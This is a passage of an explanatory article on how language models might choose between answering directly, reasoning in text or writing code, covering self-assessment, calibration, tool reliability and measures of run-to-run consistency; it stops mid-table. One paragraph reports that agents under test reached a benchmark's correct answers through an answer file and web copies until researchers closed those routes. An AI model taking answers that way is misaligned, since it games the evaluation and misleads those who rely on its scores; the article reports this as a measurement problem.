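# Whether language models can choose the right solving method: self-knowledge, tool reliability and repeated runs

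## The choice of method and what a model must know to make it

A large language model is a program that continues text, and people use it to solve problems by giving it the problem as the text to continue. It can usually reach an answer by more than one method, such as writing the answer immediately, writing out its reasoning first, or writing a short program for other software to run. These methods differ in how much computation they take and how often they succeed, by amounts that depend on the model and the problem. Researchers have recently begun to ask whether a model can pick the right method for a given problem, and what it would have to know about itself and its tools to do so.

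A model asked to multiply 48,371,926 by 70,355,184 can answer at once, reason in words or write code. Long multiplication of two eight-digit numbers takes 64 single-digit products and a sum of eight rows, with carries throughout. If the model answers at once, it has to write the leading digits first, although these depend on carries from columns further right. If it reasons in words, it can write out each row in turn, but the text is long and there are dozens of chances to make a mistake. If it writes code, one line is enough and the arithmetic is exact.

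Some models need the code more than others. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of where algebraic reasoning breaks down, tested models on multiplication. Frontier models (the most capable of their time) stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits, while the accuracy of smaller models collapsed at four. Every model failed at fifteen. On those figures, a strong model has a better than even chance of getting the product above right without help, and a small one has almost no chance.

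### Runs, temperature and tool calls

A model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a short group of digits. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws in proportion to the model's probabilities. One unusual draw early on can change the rest of the text, so one run (a complete attempt at a prompt) can end in a right answer and another run of the same prompt in a wrong one.

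Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. A tool is an outside program that the model can call, such as a calculator, a web search or a code executor. To call a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The surrounding software detects the request, runs the tool and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. With code execution, the request is a program and the result is the program's printed output.

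A model with a code interpreter can still give a wrong answer, even though the interpreter's arithmetic may be exact. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models to add two numbers of equal length and "write just the answer", with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B all fell well below full accuracy as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at twenty digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better with code execution, usually by running a short Python script. Its remaining mistakes came from runs in which it skipped the tool or miscopied the tool's correct result.

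### Origins in 2022

In November 2022, two groups published the idea of having a program do the computation. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, worked mainly with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. They showed it a few worked examples with solutions written in Python. The model then wrote a similar program for the new problem, and a Python interpreter ran it. Chen and colleagues argued that models are good at setting up a problem but poor at carrying out the computation, especially when a step repeats many times. If each of fifty additions independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all fifty are right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

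Gao and colleagues compared three methods on the same problems. One of their datasets, GSM8K, consists of grade-school word problems. They made another, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits.

| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-Hard (same, large numbers) | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 |
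| AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 90.9 | 86.0 | 92.5 |
| Repeat Copy (repeating words to order) | 81.3 | 68.8 | 90.6 |

*Problems solved by Codex, in per cent, as Gao and colleagues reported them.*

Large numbers cut the success rate of written reasoning by almost two thirds, while code kept most of its success. The main failure was in the arithmetic, since Codex wrote nearly the same steps for the original and large-number versions in 16 of the 25 pairs that the researchers inspected. Code comes first in every row, but its lead over the next best method ranges from under 2 points to 38, and on the last two tasks written reasoning did worse than no reasoning at all. Chen and colleagues found an average gain of about 12% for code over chain of thought across eight datasets. They also tried using a calculator to correct the equations inside a written chain of thought. This raised Codex's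 score on GSM8K from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% when the model wrote a whole program.

The other root is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, July 2022), a study of self-assessment from the AI company Anthropic that used models of up to 52 billion parameters. It defines two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when shown one of its own answers and asked whether the answer is right. P(IK), for "I know", is the predicted probability that the model will answer correctly, based on the question alone. To train models to predict P(IK), the researchers drew 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and used the fraction that were right as the target, so 20 right answers gave a target of two thirds.

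That target is what a model needs to choose a method, except that it covers only one way of answering. Kadavath and colleagues did not ask their models to compare methods, while the models in the two papers on code were not asked for a forecast. In 2022 the researchers chose the method themselves, for a whole dataset at a time.

### The decision rule

Let p_s(x) be the success probability of method s on problem x, meaning the share of runs in which this particular model, using s, solves x. Let V be the value of a right answer and c_s the expected cost of using s, in the same units. The rule is to choose the method s that maximises

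p_s(x)·V − c_s.

Suppose a right answer earns 100 points. Reasoning in text succeeds 70% of the time and carries a 1-point penalty, while writing code succeeds 85% of the time and carries a 5-point penalty. The expected score is then 70 − 1 = 69 for text and 85 − 5 = 80 for code, so the model should write code.

For two methods the rule has a simpler form, which *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) derives for tools. Calling the tool is worthwhile if and only if the gain in success probability exceeds the extra cost divided by the value of success. Here that threshold is (5 − 1)/100, or 4 percentage points, and code exceeds it with a gain of 15. The threshold rises as the value of success falls. If a right answer were worth only 20, the threshold would be 20 points, and the model should stay with text, which would be worth 13 to code's 12. If the extra cost counts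 for nothing, the threshold is zero, and even a gain of a hundredth of a point justifies a call. Zeng and colleagues point out that much current training works this way, since it rewards the right answer and ignores the cost of reaching it. A model that calls tools constantly may therefore be doing what its training rewarded.

Before language models existed, the computer scientist John Rice framed algorithm selection as predicting, from measurable features of a problem instance, which algorithm will perform best on it. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) traces per-instance algorithm selection back to him. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a similar model from psychology, Lieder and Griffiths's 2017 model of how people choose between mental strategies. In it, the value of a strategy is its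 expected utility minus its expected time, weighted by what the person could have earned in that time. People learn to use features of the problem to predict utility and time separately. They also have to try strategies they are unsure of. Someone who has succeeded fifty times with one strategy and failed twice with another can find out whether the two failures were bad luck only by trying the second strategy again.

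A high p_s(x) need not mean that the model knows anything. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to Owain Evans. If asked for a composite integer between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers in that range at random will be right about three times in four. This doesn't matter for choosing a method, because the rule depends only on how often a method works.

### When the choice takes place

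Someone can apply the rule once for a whole type of task by running each method on a sample of problems, comparing the average results net of cost, and using the winner, the best fixed method, on every problem of that type. The model needs no self-knowledge for this. It is also the usual practice. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most prompting techniques apply a single style of reasoning to every problem.

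Choosing a method once per problem can work better than always using the same one, provided that the methods succeed on different problems. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 describe entities taken from real chat logs and scored the descriptions for factual accuracy. The model scored 0.85 without web search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. Taking the better of the two results for each entity gave 0.94, with search used on 39% of them. When the model decided for itself whether to search, it did so on 32% of the entities and scored 0.85. The 0.94 is a ceiling that no real chooser should expect to reach, because GPT-5.5 ran at temperature 1 and picking the better result afterwards also picks up lucky runs. In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, choosing with perfect hindsight among ways of reasoning through logic problems raised accuracy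 by up to 40 points, which is a ceiling for the same reason.

A model can also choose a method again after each step of a run. Chen and colleagues used an early version of this for one dataset. In a problem about two trains, the program returned 2.05 hours, which still had to be converted to a clock time, so they showed the model examples that taught it to signal when the program's output needed further reasoning in words. *ToolGate* (2026) evaluates each proposed tool call separately and considers it worth making only if the information is expected to improve final performance enough to justify the resources the call uses. Choosing within a run lets the model use everything the run has produced so far, but these choices are harder to evaluate because a single run doesn't show what would have happened without the call.

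Oh and Gobet cite a 2025 finding by Luo and colleagues that models which start with a poor approach seldom recover, and that their performance drops by nearly 20%. If this holds generally, waiting to correct a bad start is risky, and success depends mostly on the approach a model chooses before its first step.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

The model has at best a forecast of p_s(x), which can be good in one respect and poor in another.

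Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate. A well-calibrated model solves about 80% of the problems to which it gives 80% confidence. Kadavath and colleagues measure calibration by sorting the confidence values into ten equal groups and averaging the gap between mean confidence and success rate in each group. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked success has higher confidence than a randomly picked failure; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that psychologists have other names for these two ideas and call discrimination metacognitive sensitivity.

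A model can be well calibrated without discriminating between problems, and it can discriminate without being well calibrated. If a model solves 60% of a set of problems and assigns each one a 60% chance of success, it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Discrimination is perfect but calibration very poor when a model assigns 20% to every problem it will solve and 10% to every problem it will fail.

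The Brier score takes in both. It is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities:

B = (1/N) Σ (p_i − c_i)²,

where p_i is the forecast for attempt i and c_i is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. If the true success probability on a problem is q and the forecast is p, the expected score works out at (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the luck of the individual run, which no forecaster can remove.

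Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to forecast its own success on trivia questions, then tested its forecasts on other tasks. On arithmetic, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.928 and a Brier score of 0.194 (lower is better). Training on arithmetic and other tasks as well raised the AUROC modestly, to 0.987, but greatly improved the Brier score, to 0.042. The trivia-trained model's forecasts therefore already separated easy sums from hard ones well, but the probabilities were inaccurate. On Lambada, which tests supplying the missing last word of a passage, its forecasts were consistently low and had a Brier score of 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

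A low Brier score can also be misleading. If a model fails nine times in ten, forecasting a 10% chance of success on every problem scores 0.09 without distinguishing the problems it can solve from those it can't. Kadavath and colleagues give this warning about their own GSM8K scores, since the model got most of those questions wrong.

### Which errors spoil the choice

In the earlier example, the true rates are 70% for text and 85% for code, and the threshold is 4 points. If the model overstates both rates by 10 points, it forecasts 80% and 95%. It then values text at 79 and code at 90, so it writes code, as it would with accurate forecasts. The choice is unchanged because equal errors cancel when the two methods are compared.

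Now suppose the model forecasts a 95% chance of success with text and 99% with code. Text scores 95 − 1 = 94 and code scores 99 − 5 = 94, so the model no longer has a reason to choose code, even though it still ranks code as more likely to succeed. Overconfidence has shrunk a true gap of 15 points to 4, which is exactly how many more points are deducted for code than for text. This is hard to avoid near the top of the scale. Once the forecast for text reaches 96%, no forecast for code can make code win, because at most 4 points remain. Wu and colleagues observe more generally that a tool can add no more than what the model lacks without it.

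Models also make the opposite error. According to Zeng and colleagues, they tend to underrate what they can do without tools and to treat tool output as almost certainly right, so they overestimate the benefit of calling a tool. This would do no harm in the example, where code is the right choice anyway, but it does harm on problems where text would have worked just as well.

A model can have a better overall forecasting score, such as the Brier score, and still choose the worse method. Suppose one forecaster puts text at 80% and code at 95%, as before, and another puts them at 78% and 81%. The second is closer to the truth on both methods, with expected Brier scores of 0.216 for text and 0.129 for code, against 0.220 and 0.138 for the first. But it values text at 77 and code at 76, so it chooses text, which is the worse choice. Its errors are small, but it overestimates text and underestimates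 code, which leaves its two forecasts only three points apart.

An error shared by the model's forecasts for text and code cancels when it chooses between them, but can mislead it when it may also decline to answer or ask for help. Suppose a person can solve the problem for certain at a cost of 15, which makes asking worth 85. Code is truly worth 80, so the model should ask. If both forecasts are 10 points too high, the model values code at 90 and uses it instead. The error does not cancel here because the value of asking does not depend on the model's estimate of its own ability. Damage from wrong answers works in the same way. If a wrong answer does damage L, each method is worth p_s(x)·(V + L) − L − c_s. The separate L term cancels when the model compares two methods, so the damage only gives more weight to the difference in their chances of success. The term remains when the model compares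 a method with not answering.

A model choosing between methods needs accurate estimates of how much their chances of success differ, while a model deciding whether to abstain or ask for help needs accurate estimates of the chances themselves. A test of one ability is weak evidence about the other.

### What the model must know and do

The rule asks for five things, and a model can have some of them without the rest.

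To choose well, a model needs to estimate how well it would do with each method. A judgement such as "this is too hard for me" covers only the method the model would use unaided. Wu and colleagues distinguish need, which depends on the model and the task, from utility, which also depends on the tool. When they forced GPT-OSS-120B to search the web in the entity task described above, its results improved on 154 of the 350 entities where it had done poorly or middlingly alone, but worsened on 48 of the 150 where it had done well. Llama 3.2 3B failed all 1,000 problems when the researchers asked it to square numbers of up to 40 digits unaided. It failed all 1,000 again with a calculator because it could not use the tool properly. Such a model needs help, but the calculator would not provide it.

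The estimates also have to distinguish between problems. If they are right on average but the same for every problem, the rule always picks the best fixed method. Even good discrimination for each method may not be enough. If the same problems are easy or hard for both text and code, a model could score a high AUROC on both and still be unable to predict where code would make a difference. The model has to estimate how the gap between the two methods' chances of success changes from problem to problem.

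Zeng and colleagues split GSM8K into problems that each model solved in at least half of eight runs without tools and problems that it did not. With a code interpreter available, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 98.0% to 86.5% on the easier group and rose from 11.9% to 62.9% on the harder group. Some of this contrast is probably an artefact. If the same eight runs were used both to sort the problems and to calculate the scores without tools, chance would make those scores too high on the easier group and too low on the harder one. The frequency of calls is stronger evidence that the model did not know when it needed the interpreter. It made 0.86 calls per problem on the easier group and 0.88 on the harder, whereas a model that knew would probably have made noticeably fewer calls on the easier group.

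A model also can't judge difficulty simply as a person would. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better at adding long numbers when their length was a multiple of three, apparently because its software splits digits into groups of three before the model processes them.

The estimated success rate of any method that uses a tool has to reflect the tool's present state. The 85% for code comes from past runs with a working interpreter. Suppose the interpreter now returns a wrong result a fraction r of the time, in the normal format and with no error message, and that a wrong result always leads to a wrong answer. The value of code is then 85(1 − r) − 5, which falls below the 69 for text once r exceeds about 13%. A model that relies on what it learned about code interpreters in general will keep choosing code well past that point.

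A model needs some awareness of how its results vary between runs. Success on 70% of attempts can mean that it solves each problem in seven runs out of ten, or that it always solves seven problems in ten and never solves the other three. Suppose each text run deducts one point from the score and checking an answer deducts nothing. In the first case, a second text run after a failure raises success to 1 − 0.3², or 91%, with an average of 1.3 runs per problem. The score is then 89.7, which is higher than the score for code. In the second case, the extra run achieves nothing, and the model should send the three problems it always fails to another method. One run per problem cannot distinguish the two cases, so repeated runs need their own measures.

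Finally, a model must act on its estimate. The literature on metacognition, which Liu and colleagues survey, distinguishes monitoring, where a system assesses its own processes, from control, where it acts on the assessment. Everything discussed so far is monitoring. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) define each model's need for a tool by its own measured performance and compare that need with the tool calls it makes. Across four models, need and calls did not match on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. They attribute the mismatch partly to failures between recognising a need and making the call, which they name the knowing-doing gap. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite mismatch in GPT-5.5, which sometimes called a tool after reporting that it needed no help. In a model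 with such a gap, better forecasts may change the choices little.

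## Measuring how much answers vary between runs

The success probability p_s(x) is the share of runs that succeed, so measuring it requires running the same prompt repeatedly. The results can differ even when the model, the prompt and every setting stay the same.

### Why one prompt gives different results

Setting the temperature to 0 removes sampling, a major source of variation between runs. The same prompt should then produce the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

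Answers can vary even at temperature 0 because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1000.4 down to 1000 twice and ends with 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1001. A model's token probabilities come from very long sums like this. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the batch size can affect how the hardware divides up the sums, so other users' requests can alter the last digits of a probability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists batch size and the order in which the hardware schedules its work among the causes of variation at temperature 0. It cites a 2025 analysis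 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

The effect of such a small error depends on the token probabilities. Suppose there are two candidate tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p. The model computes a score for each, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between the scores. A small error δ in d moves p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.01, p moves by 0.0025 when it is 0.5, by 0.0016 when it is 0.2 or 0.8, and by only 0.00001 when it is 0.999. With the same random number, the model picks a different token only if that number falls between the old and new values of p. That interval is 250 times wider at 0.5 than at 0.999, so nearly all the changes happen at tokens with probabilities from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

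At temperature 0, an error changes the output only when the two leading tokens are almost tied. An error of 0.01 can reverse 50.2% against 49.8%, but not 80% against 20%. Even so, small chances add up over a long run. If each of 5,000 tokens has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, about 39% of runs will contain at least one change, and every later token will then follow from different text. If the change affects the token that opens a block of code, the run may even switch method.

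Answers can also vary because things outside the model change. Web pages are added and removed, search engines reorder their results, and tools time out. In customer service tests, a second language model often plays the customer, and its replies can differ from run to run. Neither a temperature of 0 nor perfectly repeatable arithmetic would remove this variation.

### pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency

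Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each run, independently of its other runs. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, called pass@k. The chance that all k succeed is p^k, called pass^k. If the model solves a task 80% of the time, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%, and its pass^5 is 0.8^5, or 33%. Pass@5 matters to a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works, while pass^5 matters to an airline that needs its refund assistant to treat five identical requests correctly.

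Both measures have to be calculated for each task and then averaged, because sets of tasks with different values of p can have the same average accuracy. Raising an observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. The better estimate is the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs in which every run succeeded. For example, if four of five runs succeed, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.60, whereas squaring 0.8 gives 0.64.

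Rabanser and colleagues use a measure that treats reliable failure and reliable success alike. If p̂_t is the share of K runs in which the model solved task t, outcome consistency over T tasks is

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂_t − 1)².

A task contributes 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. A task that succeeds in four of five runs contributes 0.36, and one that succeeds in three contributes 0.04.

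A pure coin-flip task ought to score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. Five runs cannot split evenly, and a fair coin occasionally comes up the same way five times in a row. In general the expected score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

The second term comes from chance. The variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/K, and doubling p̂ multiplies its variance by four. At p = 0.5, the first term is zero and the second is 1/K, which is 0.2 for five runs and 0.33 for three. Scores from different numbers of runs therefore cannot be compared without adjustment.

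The corrected score is (K·C_out − 1)/(K − 1), which removes the chance term on average. Adding 1 to this score and halving the result gives the probability that two new runs of the same task will have the same outcome. For example, an outcome consistency of 0.60 from five runs gives a corrected score of 0.50, which means that two runs agree 75% of the time. For the coin-flipper, the corrected score is 0, and two runs agree half the time.

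Anyone comparing published figures also needs to check their date. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the preprint by Rabanser and colleagues used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so a task solved in four of five runs scored the same as one solved in three. The researchers corrected the formula in the final paper.

### Two models with 50% accuracy

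One model might always solve the same half of the tasks and always fail the other half, while another might have a 50% chance of solving each task.

| | Always the same half | Coin flip on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 50% | 96.9% |
| pass^5 | 50% | 3.1% |
| Expected outcome consistency, five runs | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Average runs used, stopping at a success or after five | 3.0 | 1.9 |

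*Two imaginary models that a single run per task cannot tell apart.*

If someone can check the answers, for instance by running tests on a program, retrying lets the coin-flipper solve nearly every task, using about two runs per task on average. The other model solves no more tasks than before and uses more runs, because it spends all five on each task it cannot solve. Without a way to check, retrying gives the coin-flipper's user a mixture of right and wrong answers. Whether a vote among them would help depends on how the wrong answers are distributed.

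The two models also differ in how predictable their results are. Someone who knew which half of the tasks the first model can solve could forecast every result. For the coin-flipper, the best possible forecast is 50% each time, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. A low AUROC for forecasts made before a run may therefore reflect luck in the runs as well as poor self-knowledge. Rabanser and colleagues argue that predictability matters for safety too, because if failures fall on a fixed set of tasks, developers can find those tasks and put guardrails around them.

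### Repeated runs of agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks through a series of actions such as searches, file edits and database changes. Some tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and running code. The rest came from τ-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the booking database ends up correct. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. They set the temperature to 0 where they could. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before acting, did not allow this, so they ran at their providers' default settings.

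Outcome consistency, averaged over the two benchmarks, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues call it low across all models, although 0.87 is much better than "low" suggests. They find no reliable improvement in the newest models. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had an outcome consistency of 0.60 on GAIA and succeeded in 62.8% of its runs, which is a good deal of variation for such a recent model.

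The individual results are easier to interpret as counts of tasks. The paper reports five runs per task, but the published τ-bench scores are consistent with three. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page gives an accuracy of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs would make 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%. With three runs per task, an outcome consistency of 0.829 means that GPT-5.5 got the same result every time on 21 tasks and mixed results on the other five. A task that a model solves half the time would score 0.33 on average over three runs, so these scores overstate consistency more than scores from five runs would.

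A weak model can be consistent because it keeps failing. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page gives an accuracy of 20.5%, or 16 successes in 78 runs, whereas GPT-5.5 had 16 failures in 78. Claude 3 Haiku got the same result in all three runs on 19 tasks, only two fewer than GPT-5.5. Its other seven tasks had mixed results, so each included at least one success. That leaves at most nine successes, enough for three tasks solved every time, so Claude 3 Haiku failed at least 16 of the 19 consistent tasks in every run.

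Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. The lowest possible score rises as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. If a model's chance of success, p, were 12.9% on every GAIA task, which is Claude 3 Haiku's average there, the term (2p − 1)² alone would give it 0.55. At GPT-5.5's 62.8%, the same calculation gives 0.07. Claude 3 Haiku's actual score on GAIA was 0.84, level with the best in the table. Comparing two models on outcome consistency makes sense only if their accuracies are about equally far from 50%.

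Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Google's lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.85 over the two benchmarks against 0.81 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.73 against 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a problem, which makes their runs more varied. For these pairs, sampling settings are a simpler possible explanation for some or all of the difference. The researchers ran the Pro models at default settings because they classed them as reasoning models, and ran the Flash models, which they did not, at temperature 0.

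Across runs, agents varied less in which actions they took than in the order in which they took them. For each pair of runs, the researchers compared how often the agent used each type of action, and counted the edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. According to Princeton's *Methodology* page, they compared only successful runs. If one run searches, opens a page and runs code, and another searches, runs code and opens the page, the two score 1 on action types but only 0.33 on order. Averaged over both benchmarks, the models scored from 0.77 to 0.90 on types and from 0.58 to 0.78 on order. Part of this gap is built into the measures, because runs with identical sequences must have the same mix of actions, but runs with the same mix can order them differently. The result still suggests that an agent's broad choice of tools varies less than its plan for using them.

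Resource use also varied between runs. The resource scores, which combine quantities such as money, time and the number of calls, ranged from 0.68 to 0.81. By the paper's formula, these scores correspond to a standard deviation of about 21% to 39% of the average for a typical quantity. The cost c_s in the decision rule is an expected cost, so estimating it also requires repeated runs.

Before the final version, the researchers found that their agents could access GAIA's correct answers through a file that contained them and through copies of the benchmark on the web. They closed these routes and reran the tests, because an agent that finds the answers in some runs but not others will look inconsistent for reasons unrelated to its ability. The researchers also warn that GAIA results at a temperature of 0 may give too favourable a picture of agents that need a higher temperature to reach their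 best accuracy.

### A stable average over unstable tasks

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) gives a full count of repeated results for one model, GLM-5.1. It tests coding agents on 16 Java programming scenarios, each with a neutral and a mildly hostile simulated user, for a total of 32 test points. The researchers ran GLM-5.1 five times on each point and used automatic checks, such as running a project's tests, to decide whether each run passed. They chose this model because it could finish many scenarios but was inconsistent enough to reveal variation, so the result is not typical of all models.

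| Passes in five runs | Test points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

*Results of GLM-5.1 on the automatic checks, as Podivilov and colleagues reported them.*

GLM-5.1 passed 72.5% of all runs. Its pass@5 was 31 out of 32, or 97%, and its pass^5 was 15 out of 32, or 47%. Its outcome consistency was 0.59, and two runs of the same test point agree about 74% of the time. The model is therefore between the two imaginary ones. If every test point had the same 72.5% chance of passing, only about six of the 32 would pass all five runs, so real differences in difficulty account for much of the pattern. Sixteen points, half the benchmark, passed some runs and failed others, although Podivilov and colleagues describe the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable points.

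The overall score still hardly moved. AgentLens averages the automatic pass rate with five scores from a language model judge, and over the five runs this index had a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of only 0.94. Most of the changes cancel out because some points switch from fail to pass while others switch from pass to fail. The counts in the table imply that the number of passes should typically vary by about two out of 32 between runs, or 6 percentage points. The pass rate makes up one sixth of the index, so this variation moves the final score by only about one point. A model can therefore have a steady benchmark score even if its results on half the individual tasks are unpredictable.

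### How many runs to make

The first step is to hold fixed everything not being studied. GLM-5.1 scored 67.3 on the AgentLens index when Podivilov and colleagues ran it on their own machines, but 60.6 through an outside service, a gap about seven times the standard deviation between runs. The scaffold, the surrounding software that prompts the model and carries out its tool calls, can matter even more. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on the same questions and found that changing only the scaffold shifted one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. A comparison of methods should therefore use one model version, provider, scaffold and temperature, and alternate between the methods so that a slow server or a changed web page affects both.

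The right number of runs per problem depends on what is being measured. To estimate a method's average accuracy, adding problems is better than repeating them. For example, a model might always solve the same half of the tasks and always fail the rest. With a budget of 1,000 runs, testing it once on each of 1,000 problems gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while testing it ten times on each of 100 problems gives a standard error of 5. If the model instead has a 50% chance of solving any task on each run, both designs give a standard error of 1.6 points.

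Error bars should be based on the number of problems, not the number of runs. The usual method is to calculate the success rate for each problem, take the standard deviation of these rates, and divide it by the square root of the number of problems. For GLM-5.1's pass rate, this gives a standard error of 5.6 points. Treating the 160 runs as 160 separate problems would give 3.5, which is too small. Even 5.6 may be slightly too small, because the 32 test points come from only 16 scenarios. To compare two methods, a researcher should run both on the same problems and apply the same calculation to the difference in success rate on each problem. This largely removes the effect of some problems being harder than others.

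Five runs per problem are a reasonable start for measuring how much a model's answers vary, but they give little information about any single problem. Five successes in five runs rule out only success probabilities below 55% at the 95% confidence level. GLM-5.1 would probably fail some of the 15 points it always passed if it were run more times. Ruling out all success probabilities below 90% takes 29 successes in a row. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers per question for their training targets, which leaves a standard error of about 9 percentage points on a problem that the model solves half the time.

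Comparing two methods on a single problem takes far more runs. In the earlier example, the model solves the problem 70% of the time in text and 85% of the time with code. If each method is run once, both succeed or both fail 64% of the time, which doesn't show which is better. Only code succeeds 25.5% of the time, and only text succeeds 10.5% of the time, so when the results differ, they favour the worse method in about 29% of cases. When two methods each succeed half the time, one will still appear better in half of all such trials, and choosing it afterwards would mistake luck for skill.

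| True success rates | Gap in points | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 30 | 29 |
| 70% and 85% | 15 | 118 |
| 81% and 85% | 4 | about 1,400 |

*Approximate runs needed on one problem for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.*

In the earlier example, code was worth the extra resources if it raised the chance of success by more than 4 percentage points. Measuring a gap that small on one problem would take thousands of runs, which would use far more resources than choosing the wrong method once. Repeated runs on a single problem are therefore useful mainly for finding large gaps. To find smaller ones, researchers need to pool results from many similar problems.

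## Finding out which method works on which problem

To grade a model's choice of method, a researcher has to know how the other methods would have done. A model that answers a multiplication problem in text and gets it wrong may still have chosen the better method, since code might have failed more often. To find out, the researcher has to run every method on the same problem several times and compare the success rates.

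### The procedure

Each method needs an exact definition before the runs begin, covering the wording of the prompt, the tools, the temperature and the limit on answer length. The length limit alone can change the result, because a tight limit favours answering at once over reasoning at length. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Teng-Ruei Chen (2026) ran three open models 30 times on each of 500 competition mathematics problems, with a limit of 65,536 tokens. A limit of 8,192 tokens would have cut the accuracy of Nemotron Super 49B by 7.3 percentage points and that of Nemotron Nano 9B by 4.6, but would have made almost no difference to Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote short answers. Chen compared models rather than methods, but the same calculation works for methods.

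The researcher then runs each method K times on each of N problems to estimate p_s(x). Two averages follow from these estimates:

F = max over s of (1/N) Σ p_s(x)

R = (1/N) Σ [max over s of p_s(x)]

F is the accuracy of the best fixed method. R is the accuracy of a chooser that knows every success probability and picks the best method for each problem before the run. R − F is the most accuracy that choosing per problem can add. If cost matters, the researcher replaces p_s(x) with p_s(x)·V − c_s in both formulas.

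The order of the two operations matters. Suppose text always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while code does the reverse. Each method then averages 50%, so F is 50%, but R is 100%. Algorithm selection researchers call the chooser that scores F the single best solver and the one that scores R the virtual best solver, as in *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?*.

A useful test set needs problems on which the methods' results differ. For Chen's three models, F was 96.1% and R was 97.4%, so even perfect knowledge of which method works on which problem would have added only 1.3 points. All three models solved 243 of the 500 problems in every run, so no choice could be wrong on those problems.

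### Code against words

In the 2022 results from Codex, code scored highest on every task shown earlier. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2025) got more mixed results in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*. They tested six models, the newest from 2024, on 14 tasks that a program can solve in principle. GPT-4o scored higher on nine tasks when told to use only text, and on five when told to use only code. Code raised its multiplication score from 38% to 100% but lowered its score on questions about dates from 88% to 64%.

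The better method also depended on the model. The researchers ran o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on five of the tasks.

| Task | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, code | o1-preview, text | o1-preview, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
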